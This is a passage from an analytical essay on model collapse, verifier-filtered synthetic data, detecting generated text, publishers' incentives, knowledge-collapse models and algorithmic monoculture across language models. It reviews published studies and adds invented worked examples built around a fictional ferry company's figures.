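Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse what happens when this loop repeats. They use linear regression, where the model estimates a set of coefficients θ* that link inputs x to an output y. The verifier has a rough idea of the coefficients, represented by a ball with centre θ<sub>c</sub> and radius r that contains the true values. It accepts a generated example if

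$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \;\leq\; r\,\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

where σ<sub>c</sub> allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ<sub>c</sub> and θ*, and a smaller r makes it more selective.

In a single round, filtering reduces the variance of the next estimate by discarding generated examples that the verifier rates as implausible. It also pulls the estimate towards θ<sub>c</sub>, which can add bias. The new model is better than the old one if the reduction in variance outweighs any added bias and enough examples pass the filter.

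Yi and colleagues prove that, over many rounds, the model converges to θ<sub>c</sub>, which they call the verifier's "knowledge center", if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A more selective verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the endpoint. The table shows an invented case with a single coefficient and no random noise. The true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 11, and each round closes a fifth of the gap between the model's estimate and the verifier's centre.

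| Rounds | Estimate that starts at 8 | Error | Estimate that starts at 14 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 14.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10.02 | 0.02 | 11.98 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 10.68 | 0.68 | 11.32 | 1.32 |
| Limit | 11.00 | 1.00 | 11.00 | 1.00 |

Both models end up better than they started, but the first passes the true value and then gets worse. A developer who measured progress with the same verifier wouldn't notice the decline, because the model's outputs would keep getting closer to what the verifier accepts.

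Yi and colleagues also tested the loop on images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Each time, a verifier kept the 10% of images of each digit that looked most real. The generator's FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones as a group, fell to 21.2. The same kind of generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.6. The strongest verifier had been trained on all 60,000 real images, so the generator was learning from them indirectly. With weaker verifiers, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

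Their language experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a small model that they first trained on an eighth of a set of news summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the articles, and the researchers kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The scores rose and then levelled off. Without the filter, they fluctuated around the starting score. The filter therefore improved the model, but the model did not collapse without it. Word overlap is also a poor test of truth, since one wrong figure barely lowers it.

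The theory assumes that one correct set of coefficients exists. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single "true model", so the proof suggests how such loops might behave in language models but does not predict it.

### How strict a filter should be

A biased verifier limits how good the model can get, but even a perfectly accurate one can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that knows the true value and accepts an answer if its error is at most δ. In the paper's regression setting, a generated answer's error is the model's own error on that question plus random noise, which plays the role of sampling temperature.

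With enough noise, the noise sometimes happens to cancel the model's error, so some answers pass on questions the model usually gets wrong, and the model can learn from them. With too little noise, most answers that pass are to questions the model already handles well, and retraining on them barely reduces its error, however strict the filter is. Too much noise is also harmful, so an intermediate amount works best.

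When the noise is large compared with both the model's error and the threshold δ, halving δ cuts the inherited part of the squared error to about a sixteenth and roughly halves the number of accepted answers. Repeated rounds shrink the initial error geometrically. Progress can be very slow with a loose threshold, because the number of rounds needed grows at least as fast as the square of the ratio of δ to the noise.

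These gains apply when retraining updates every coefficient. Developers often update only some of a language model's weights to save computation. In the regression equivalent, the frozen coefficients keep their errors, which act as extra noise in the training examples. A stricter filter leaves fewer examples to average out that noise, so tightening the filter lowers the prediction error at first and then raises it.

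Sheen and Zhou also tested the filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. A model generated noisy ratings, and the filter accepted those close enough to the human ones. An intermediate threshold gave the lowest test error, whether retraining updated all the coefficients or only half. When the researchers kept the number of accepted examples fixed, a tight threshold did best. A strict filter therefore seems to do harm mainly by leaving too few examples, which a developer can partly fix by generating more. However, the human ratings were also noisy, and the experiment retrained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model.

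### Filters that narrow the output

Selection can also reduce variety even when everything it keeps is good. Suppose half of a model's articles are lists and half are ordinary paragraphs, and reviewers accept 90% of the lists and 80% of the rest. If each new model reproduces the mix that the reviewers accepted, this small preference compounds with each round, and lists make up 76% of the output after ten rounds, 91% after 20 and 99.7% after 50.

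Ferbach and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2024. As Yi and colleagues describe it, when an external reward determines which outputs the next model trains on, the model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs, and variety collapses. A check that tests only whether answers are true needn't have this effect if it accepts all true answers at the same rate.

A verifier with too little data can have a similar effect, even if it doesn't favour any kind of output. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider institutions such as hospitals and banks that can't pool their records, so each checks generated data against its own records. The filter then removes rare but valid cases from elsewhere because they look like errors.

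In their model, each round keeps the outputs closest to a target typical of the local data and adds them to all the earlier data. Accumulating data without a filter keeps variance from vanishing, but Qiao and colleagues prove that with this kind of selection it shrinks to zero anyway. After t rounds, the variance is at most of the order

$$t^{-\psi}$$

where ψ is a positive constant that depends on the selection. This is a power law, which falls quickly at first and then slowly. If ψ were 0.5, for example, variance would halve each time the number of rounds quadrupled. The original data stay in the pool but make up an ever smaller share of it. The proof assumes that the data follow a bell curve and that the filter has a single target, so it wouldn't apply to a test that accepts any correct program.

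Qiao and colleagues then trained image generators for ten rounds, keeping one in four generated images in each round. The reference images were unevenly divided among ten parties. The table gives the FID scores (lower is better).

| Selection method | CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | STL-10 (objects and animals) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| K-means | 102 | 89 | 87 |
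| CenterMatch | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| CovMatch | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Shared average of all parties | 85 | 69 | 75 |
| Separate proxy for each party | 71 | 65 | 69 |

CenterMatch and CovMatch, which compare generated images with the local reference set, did worse than random selection on objects and animals. They did better on faces, perhaps because faces share so much structure that even a biased sample is informative. The existing methods also reduced collapse when the reference images were evenly divided.

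The last two rows are two versions of Qiao and colleagues' remedy. Each party computes a blend of its own data and a shared stand-in, and sends only the blend. In the simpler version, a server averages the blends over several rounds to approximate the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution closest overall to all the parties' data. The filter then compares generated images with this average. The other version builds a separate stand-in for each party and selects images that together suit all of them. Qiao and colleagues warn that if most parties are biased, this method could impose their shared bias on everyone.

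In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) tested a filter that selects directly for variety by keeping the documents whose phrases least often repeat earlier ones. Mitchell fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for six generations entirely on generated text, keeping 40 of the 80 documents produced in each generation. The final model produced 42% more distinct three-word sequences than one trained on randomly selected documents, used a 30% larger vocabulary and repeated itself 19% less. A more conventional filter, which kept documents where the model's next-word probabilities were most spread out, had no significant effect on any of these measures.

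The filter slowed the loss of variety but didn't stop it. Mitchell ran only one chain of models for each condition and compared documents from the final models, so the significance tests don't show how much the results would vary if the whole experiment were repeated. The filter also selects for much the same property that the outcome measures test, and neither the filter nor the measures check for truth, so a document full of original falsehoods would pass easily. Mitchell also cites work by Guo and colleagues in which filtering for grammatical acceptability made collapse worse, so filtering for one kind of quality can damage another.

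### What a program can check

Sheen and Zhou list three common types of verification: comparison with known answers, automated checks such as running code, and judgments by another model. The first two can have a false acceptance rate close to zero, at least for what they cover. A program can run generated code against a set of tests in seconds, and a proof checker can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones. Neither is trained on web pages that might contain the same errors as the model's training data.

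Even these checks miss some errors. Code can pass all the tests and still fail on an input they don't cover. A proof checker can't verify whether the formal statement means what its author intended. A model can also reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning, which comparing answers won't detect.

Open factual prose has no such check. Even if a program could look up Tarn Ferries' growth rate, the same article might contain 20 other claims, each needing a different source. Checking the article could easily take more work than generating it.

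A developer could ask another model to judge the article instead. But if that model learned the 17.5% figure from the same web pages, it would accept articles that repeat the figure and reject those that give the true 2.5%. Yi and colleagues' convergence result suggests that a model repeatedly retrained on the accepted articles would settle on the false figure.

### Removing generated text altogether

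Another approach is to identify generated text and train on the rest. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested a variant of this. They repeatedly fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on mixtures of Wikipedia text and text from earlier generations of the models. A detector estimated how likely each sample was to be machine-generated. The program then drew a new training set at random, giving samples that looked human-written a higher chance of selection rather than deleting the suspicious ones.

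Models trained on the unweighted mixture got worse over nine generations, and the weighting prevented this. Compared with the unweighted mixture, it lowered the final perplexity by 1.5% to 7.4% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, sampling method and data mixture, and by 26% in the twelfth.

When the mixture was half human and half generated, weighting the samples worked better than using a perfect detector to remove all the generated text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen generated samples are useful. The larger amount of training may also have contributed. Their program drew one and a half times as many samples as the mixture contained, or three times as many as perfect removal left, though many of the draws were repeats.

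Their detector correctly classified 94.8% of samples on text like its training data and 86.1% on unfamiliar subjects and text from GPT-4, a model not included in its training data. These averages don't show how much generated text it caught or how much human text it wrongly flagged. The detector in Visokay and colleagues' web counts gives a rough estimate of both. It caught about 72.5% of generated English text and wrongly flagged 4.5% of older English pages.

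Suppose a developer applies that detector to 10,000 English pages, a third of them generated. It removes about 2,400 generated pages and 300 human ones, and the generated share falls from 33% to 13%. Some groups of writers would lose a much larger share of their text. The same detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of older pages that mixed English with another language, and removing those pages would reduce variety. The detector may also catch far less text from the newest models, since He and Govindan's classifier completely missed the text from some of them.

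A watermark could make detection more reliable. A model's developer builds a hidden statistical pattern into its choice of words, and a program given the pattern can check text for it. Xie and Hu list watermarking among the proposed ways to keep synthetic data out of training sets. But it only works on text from models whose developers take part, and rewriting the text can remove the pattern. If 60% of generated pages came from watermarked models and the pattern survived in 80% of those, a perfect watermark detector would catch 48% of generated pages.

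Removing generated text is also an inefficient way to remove false text. Suppose 10% of the generated pages in the example contain a false claim, compared with 5% of the human-written ones. The filter only lowers the share of pages with a false claim from 6.7% to 5.6%, and about 90% of the generated pages it removes contain no false claim. If people and models made errors equally often, the filter wouldn't change the share of pages with a false claim.

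Drayson and colleagues measured how well their models predicted human text and how varied and readable the output was, but not whether the output was true. In Yu and colleagues' retrieval experiment, the generated articles contained the right answer more often than the original pages, so a perfect detector of generated text would have removed the better evidence. It would also keep a newspaper article in which a human reporter repeated the 17.5% figure, and discard an accurate summary of Tarn Ferries' annual report because a model wrote it.

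## Whether developers and publishers have reason to correct the loop

Detecting generated text, labelling samples and looking up ferry statistics all cost money, and the people who would have to pay are often not the ones who would benefit. Optimists expect competition to solve this, because a developer whose new model is worse than its last will lose customers, so it tests every model before release. If the tests go badly, it can filter its data more strictly, buy text from publishers or go back to a crawl made before ChatGPT.

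That is a good reason to expect that nobody will sell an obviously collapsed model. It gives developers less reason to remove individual false claims, because customers leave only over faults they notice. Suppose a new crawl makes a model wrong about one more fact in every thousand. A test of 1,000 questions would turn up about one extra wrong answer, which no developer could distinguish from chance. Going back to older data also has a drawback, since a crawl from 2022 contains nothing about how many passengers Tarn Ferries carried in 2025.

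### What developers do with generated text

Several developers deliberately include generated text in their training data and try to ensure its quality. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA tool for producing such text. Programs and judge models check the records, and the tool keeps rejected records along with the checks they failed so that developers can find out what went wrong. NVIDIA has used datasets built with the tool for its Nemotron models.

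Much of this text consists of web pages that a model has rephrased. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for training, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. If all 8 trillion went into the 20-trillion-token mix prepared for Arcee's largest model, they made up about 40% of it. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA rephrased fairly high-quality pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, the latest from 2025, which yielded 2.1 trillion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports repeating the best web pages and the synthetic text several times in training and leaving out the large pools of medium-quality pages.

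Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nemotron-CC* why rephrasing is appealing. Earlier collections of web text improved benchmark scores by discarding 90% of the data, which left too little for a training run of 15 trillion tokens. Rephrasing produces more text from the good pages. But Greco and colleagues cite a study in which rephrased text reduced the amount of training a model needed only when mixed with natural text. They also cite Hugging Face's *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) for the finding that the choice and variety of rephrasing prompts strongly affect the trained model's performance.

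These practices support the optimists' claim that developers actively manage their data, but rephrasing a page doesn't check its facts. NVIDIA's five prompts could turn the travel site's article into five differently worded documents that all give 17.5%. If varied wording helps a model retain a claim, as the experiments on duplicated data suggest, rephrasing could help it retain the error.

Ordinary quality filters don't select for truth either. Hugging Face, which publishes the FineWeb collection of web text, treats text as low quality if it lowers the performance of a model trained on it. A page with the wrong passenger figure passes because no benchmark includes questions about Tarn Ferries. In 2024, Hugging Face also trained small models on separate crawls and found no drastic harm from the most recent ones, although words typical of ChatGPT had become more common in them. That is encouraging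 about average quality, but the share of web text generated by models has grown a lot since then.

Even a careful developer can miss a problem until training has begun. NVIDIA was already training Nemotron 3 Nano when it found that its quality classifiers gave high scores to uninformative translated pages, such as advertisements and everyday conversations.

Developers also pay for text that people write. According to press reports from 2024, Google agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year to license its posts, and OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years. A licence gives a publisher income from original reporting, but it covers only access to the text and doesn't guarantee accuracy. Reddit users can also paste chatbot answers into their posts.

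The most detailed accounts come from companies that release their models' weights or data. The developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish what share of their training text is model-generated, whether they run detectors on new crawls, or how often they have changed the data because of a bad test result. They may well do everything the optimists expect, but outsiders can't confirm it, and a customer who wanted to choose a model for its clean training data would have little information to base the choice on.

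### Who pays for an unchecked page

Publishers of generated pages have different incentives. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) describes news sites that consist almost entirely of generated text, earn money from online advertising and appear in search results. People copied one another's articles before AI, as Druck and Smith note, but AI makes it much cheaper to flood the web with derivatives. In *The Web Is Eating Itself And Your Metrics Look Fine* (2026), the search specialist Duane Forrester partly blames answer engines, arguing that they reward publishers for content that degrades the engines' own sources.

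Suppose the travel site's page on Tarn Ferries has a 5% chance of containing a false figure. Ten minutes of checking would find it and cost $5. Checking is worth $1 to the publisher, because a few readers would otherwise stop trusting the site. Another 2,000 people will read the page or an answer based on it, and a false figure would cost each of them an average of ten cents in wasted time or bad decisions. Checking is worth 2,000 × 0.05 × $0.10, or $10, to these readers. It would leave everyone together $6 better off but the publisher $4 worse off, so the publisher doesn't check. No reader has reason to check either, because it would cost that reader $5 to save half a cent.

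A search engine could give the publisher more reason to check by demoting the whole site when it finds an error. If demotion cost the publisher $400, the expected penalty for not checking would be $20 multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Checking would then pay if the search engine caught at least one error in five, which would be hard to do for obscure figures.

### Rules against mass-produced pages

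Since March 2024, Google's spam rules have prohibited "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or programs write them. Another rule from the same month prohibits buying an expired web address and filling it with low-value text to exploit its old reputation, much like what happened to CGS.org. In April 2024, Google said its search results contained 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content, but outsiders can't repeat the company's measurement.

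Graphite found that generated articles largely don't appear in Google, which fits the claim. Results from He and Govindan suggest that Bing was less successful, at least with how-to questions. But the rules concern why someone publishes pages and how useful they are, so the bank didn't break any of them by publishing one sober report for its clients.

Deleting an English Wikipedia article usually involves about a week of discussion, but since August 2025 administrators have been able to delete one immediately if it shows clear signs that nobody reviewed a model's output. These signs include sentences addressed to the person who wrote the prompt and references to works that don't exist. Administrators can often spot them without knowing the subject, so the rule takes little effort to apply. Because it relies on such signs, though, it won't catch a tidy article with real references and a wrong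 number. Enforcing such a rule also requires volunteers, and the Greenlandic edition had only one active administrator.

### Traffic that no longer reaches publishers

AI summaries may be weakening publishers' incentives further. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for questions with quick answers, and some of those searches would have ended without a click anyway.

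If summaries did halve a site's traffic, careful publishers would be hurt most. Suppose a newspaper article costs $500 to report and earns $600 from advertising, while a generated page costs 50 cents and earns $6. After traffic halves, the newspaper loses $200 on its article, while the generated page still makes a profit of $2.50. Licence payments can make up for some of the lost revenue, but mainly for publishers large enough to negotiate them.

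Competition among developers doesn't help correct the loop and may make it worse. An assistant that sent more readers to its sources would help keep those sources in business, which would benefit every developer, but users who prefer a quick answer might switch to a rival.

### Testing a training set and testing the live web

A training set stays the same while a developer examines it, so the developer can train a small model on a sample, compare it with earlier models and hold back the release if something looks wrong. The developer can also test how a retrieval system ranks and reads pages, but a system that passes may later retrieve a page that didn't exist during the test. For example, Google's AI Overviews repeated Ray's invented story about leftover pizza within 24 hours.

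A developer can remove a bad page from its index without retraining anything. It also has more reason to remove the page than the publisher has to check it, because users may blame the assistant for a wrong answer. But someone has to notice the error, and each developer has to fix it separately. ChatGPT and Google were still describing the fictional "Perspective" update as real more than six months after Ray publicly reported it.

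### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

The supply of human knowledge depends on what publishers can afford, and also on whether people still look for information that a chatbot doesn't offer them. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024; published in *AI & Society* in January 2025) uses a simulation to examine when people would stop looking. Peterson defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth finding.

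Peterson represents knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose between three options:

- pay the full price for a random sample from the whole distribution
- pay less for a sample from an AI system, which covers only the range within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle
- do nothing

The AI system therefore leaves out roughly the outer 40% of the distribution. Public knowledge is estimated from the 100 most recent samples. People earn more the further their sample moves public knowledge towards the true distribution, and they judge each option by what it earned them before. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that existing public knowledge covers everything there is to know.

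Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as other samples, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. He describes public knowledge as 3.2 times further from the truth with the 50% discount than with no discount, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Without new generations, public knowledge lost at most the tails that the AI system left out, then stayed stable. An AI system that covered two standard deviations did little damage. People who quickly learned what rare knowledge was worth could partly offset a large discount. Peterson calls the distribution a metaphor, and the simulation doesn't measure how narrow real models are or how people respond to them.

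The simulation also models a loss of variety rather than false claims such as a wrong passenger figure. The Decoder reports Peterson's example of a user who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". That answer isn't a hallucination, but if everyone gets it, people may stop seeing other explanations.

### When people stop finding things out

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu et al. (2026) model a different danger, which can arise even when the AI system's advice is excellent. When people work something out, they learn about their own situation and add a little to shared knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critical review of the model, gives the example of a doctor whose work on a difficult diagnosis helps the patient and adds slightly to medical knowledge. AI advice replaces this effort and so removes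 the contribution to shared knowledge.

In Peterson's simulation, an AI system that covers more of the distribution does less harm, but in the model by Acemoglu et al., a more accurate system can do more harm because it gives people less reason to learn. According to MIT's summary of the paper, moderately accurate AI can be a net benefit, while very accurate AI can make people worse off. If shared knowledge falls below a critical level, people have less reason to learn, which reduces shared knowledge further.

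According to the review, this collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. Acemoglu et al. acknowledge that AI has helped scientists design proteins and given customer service staff useful background information, but also that several studies report harm to learning.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, applies a similar idea to training on generated text. The remedies for model collapse that work all bring in information from outside the loop, and Le objects that researchers treat the supply as given. For a sequence of models trained partly on one another's output, Le calculates the share of facts that the models eventually get right:

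$$q^* = \frac{\varphi}{1-(1-\varphi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)}$$

Here φ is the chance that fresh human text supplies a fact, σ is the chance that generated text passes it on intact, and u is the chance that the fact changes between one model and the next. Even perfect copying (σ = 1) spreads outdated answers if u is above zero. Le tested this by training a small model, OPT-125m, on 2,000 fictional facts that changed at a set rate. When facts changed more often, accuracy fell and outdated answers became more common. For all but the most frequent facts, the formula predicted both to within three percentage points on average.

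Le then considers the people who write the fresh text, who can ask the model instead of finding answers themselves. Suppose a right answer is worth $1, finding it yourself costs 20 cents and asking the model is free. Finding the answer yourself gains you 80 cents, so asking pays better if the model is right more than 80% of the time. Fewer people then find answers themselves, less fresh text appears and the model gets worse. If the model is right less than 80% of the time, people go back to finding answers themselves, so its accuracy settles at 80%.

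If copying is perfect, 10% of facts change between models and φ equals the share of people who find out for themselves, that share settles at about 29%. If only 5% of facts changed, it would settle at 17%. In both cases the model is right only 80% of the time, and people gain 80 cents on average, the same as if the model didn't exist. This is a version of Rogers' paradox, which Rogers described in 1988 for people who learn by copying one another.

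The experiments cover only the half of the loop that involves models. Le derives the other half from assumptions about people's costs and choices. In reality, a developer can pay people to find things out, as it does when it licenses a newspaper's archive. Users can also escape the paradox by checking an answer and doing their own research only if it fails. That helps when checking takes less work than research, as with code that a program can test. But checking Tarn Ferries' growth rate takes the same two look-ups and division as working it out.

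### The "vicious cycle" study

In autumn 2026, news sites reported that chatbots might already be narrowing human knowledge. Cawley (2026) wrote in the headline of *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* that research showed how a "vicious cycle" could cause global knowledge collapse. That research, *What and Whose Knowledge?* by Dustin Wright, Isabelle Augenstein and colleagues, also found that the variety of models' claims had generally risen over time.

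The researchers gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then measured variety by

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of claims in group i. Four equally common claims give a D of 4. If one of the four makes up 85% of the total and the others 5% each, D is only 1.8.

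For comparison, they took up to 40 pages per topic from a Google search. These pages had an average D of 3,110, while GPT-5, the most varied model, had 2,621, so search was at least 18.7% more varied. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), instead described GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, and NDTV's *Narrower Range, Uniform Responses* repeated that figure. On the same numbers, GPT-5 was about 16% less varied.

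The study didn't test a cycle. Augenstein told reporters that one could develop if popular content became more dominant and people increasingly overlooked the rest. NDTV reports that the researchers also worry that future models trained on less varied generated text could become narrower with each generation. Both are predictions, and variety has risen so far. The comparison also assumes that people would otherwise read many search results, but many people read only one or two.

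Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, which suggests that competition for accuracy may not protect variety. A customer who gets one good answer can't tell that everyone else got the same one. The measure of variety also doesn't reward accuracy, since a set of pages that gives Tarn Ferries' growth as both 2.5% and 17.5% scores higher than one that gives only the correct figure.

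## Whether these cascades can become systemic without an agent

An error can go uncorrected for years and still do little damage. If only a few tourists ever read that Tarn Ferries grew by 17.5%, the mistake hardly matters. To be systemic, a failure has to reach many institutions and disable their usual means of correction, which gives a test with four parts:

1. The error spreads faster than people and programs remove it.
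2. Many institutions depend on the same source or model.
3. The error affects decisions before people can intervene.
4. The usual checks fail along with whatever they are supposed to check.

The fictional "Perspective" update meets only some of these conditions. It persisted after Ray publicly corrected it, and several assistants repeated it, but site owners had months to investigate and could still check Google's own announcements.

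### When a false claim outgrows its corrections

Suppose each page that carries a false claim leads to b new copies a month, while publishers and search engines correct or remove a fraction δ of the copies. If N is the number of copies after t months, then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = (b-\delta)N \qquad\qquad N(t) = N_0\,e^{(b-\delta)t}$$

The claim spreads only if b, the monthly rate at which each copy produces new ones, exceeds δ, the monthly rate at which copies are corrected or removed. At b = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, the number of copies doubles about every 3.5 months, so three pages become 33 in a year. If better detection raised δ to 0.6, the number would instead halve about every seven months.

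A rewrite counts towards b only if it keeps the claim. About 61% of the planted figures survived Singh and Pawar's pipeline when it had no checks. If each page led to 0.5 rewrites a month and 61% of those rewrites kept the false figure, b would be about 0.3 and the number of copies would stay level.

In practice, neither rate is constant. More copies make a claim look better supported, which can raise b, but b falls once every site that covers the subject has repeated the claim. Ray's account gives no value for either rate. To estimate them, a researcher would need to know when every page that made the claim published it, where each page got it and when anyone corrected it.

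### One model in many institutions

Institutions that use the same model can all make the same error without passing it to one another. Suppose 20 banks extract figures from the Tarn Ferries annual report, and each bank's tool has a 5% chance of misreading the passenger total. On average, one bank gets it wrong, whether or not the tools are independent. If they are independent, comparing the banks' figures would usually reveal the mistake. If all 20 banks use the same model and it always gives them the same reading, there is a 5% chance that every bank has the same wrong figure, and comparing them would not reveal it.

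*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop. The paper quotes the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who argue that lenders' similar methods of assessing credit failed together when the economy changed.

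Their own result shows that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants. Only Ana can do the job, and the other two are interchangeable. Human recruiters judge independently, and each ranks Ana first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. An algorithm ranks her first 65% of the time, second 20% and last 15%. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

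| Your firm uses | The other firm uses | Chance that your firm hires Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Recruiter | 44% |
| Algorithm | Recruiter | 47.5% |
| Recruiter | Algorithm | 42.25% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both adopt it, each is less likely to hire Ana than if neither had. When the first firm's recruiter overlooks her, the second firm's recruiter may still rank her first, but a shared ranking removes that independent judgment.

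Monoculture can also harm the people being judged. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure how often every decision-maker fails the same person, compared with how often this would happen by chance:

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ decision-makers fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{decision-maker } i \text{ fails a person})}$$

If three employers each reject 20% of applicants independently, all three will reject 0.8% of applicants. If all three reject 4% instead, H, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate, is 5. In the experiments, training classifiers on the same data generally raised H. Building them on the same foundation model had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on a shared model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch, so a common origin isn't a reliable sign that two systems will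 make the same mistakes.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened them all by running classifiers on applicants' results from online games. The classifiers turned down 41.8% of applications on average. If their decisions had been independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have received no recommendation. The actual share was 10%. Among people who applied for ten positions, it was 4%.

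The classifiers may not be the only cause. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against the applicant many times. Some applicants may also have applied for jobs that didn't suit them. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the classifiers, 52 classifiers recommended even the least successful applicant.

For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent made-up résumés to 108 large US companies. The rejections were consistent with the companies deciding independently. But the experimenters had made the résumés about equally appealing, which removed differences in merit that could lead even independent employers to reject the same applicants. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the effect of sharing a vendor.

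Those classifiers weren't language models, but Kim and colleagues, who measured how often models make the same mistakes, also simulated hiring with language models. Each of 20 firms ranked applicants for the same job and interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some firms would have picked the same model, but that overlap would have raised the share only to about 3% if the 20 models in the study had ranked applicants independently. Most of the exclusion therefore came from agreement between different models. Some of that agreement may be justified, since an applicant who lacks the skills for a job should rank low with every firm.

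### How much independence is left

The harm from shared errors depends on how many independent opinions a group of models really provides. For n forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had a correlation (ρ) of about 0.68, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even an unlimited number of copies would be equivalent to only 1/ρ, or about 1.5. A market of ten copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The difference is within the margin of error, so there is no sign that pooling helped.

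Switching to another company's model may not restore much independence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

However, Spiro's measure overstates how many mistaken beliefs the models share. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would make the same error on each question, whatever the outcome.

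Differences in question difficulty can also create apparent monoculture. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get all the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones right. Each is 90% accurate overall, so a baseline that ignores difficulty predicts that both will be wrong on 1% of questions. Even if they fail independently on the hard questions, both will be wrong on 2% of the whole test.

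*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues used, adjusting for question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But the adjustment can also hide real monoculture. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, they too appeared uncorrelated, because the adjustment treated a question they all got wrong as a hard question.

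When models fail together, banks can't find the error by comparing their figures, whatever caused it. Whether the models fail together therefore matters more than why they do in judging whether a cascade is systemic.

### What tests of single models miss

Neumann and Singh describe a chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's classifier labels the case a crisis, and a language model writes a response suited to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress.

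Testing the language model alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because its response suits the label it received. The database also worked as intended, since it found relevant messages. A test of the whole chatbot could catch the unnecessary report, but wouldn't necessarily show which combination of parts produced it. Neumann and Singh compare such systems to a blended soup, in which a diner can taste that something is off but can't identify the ingredient.

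They give two more reasons why these failures are hard to find. Each company usually sees and controls only its own components, and the path through the system can change from one request to the next, as when a classifier's label determines which program runs next. Parts can also weaken or cancel one another's effects, so testing them separately can overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it.

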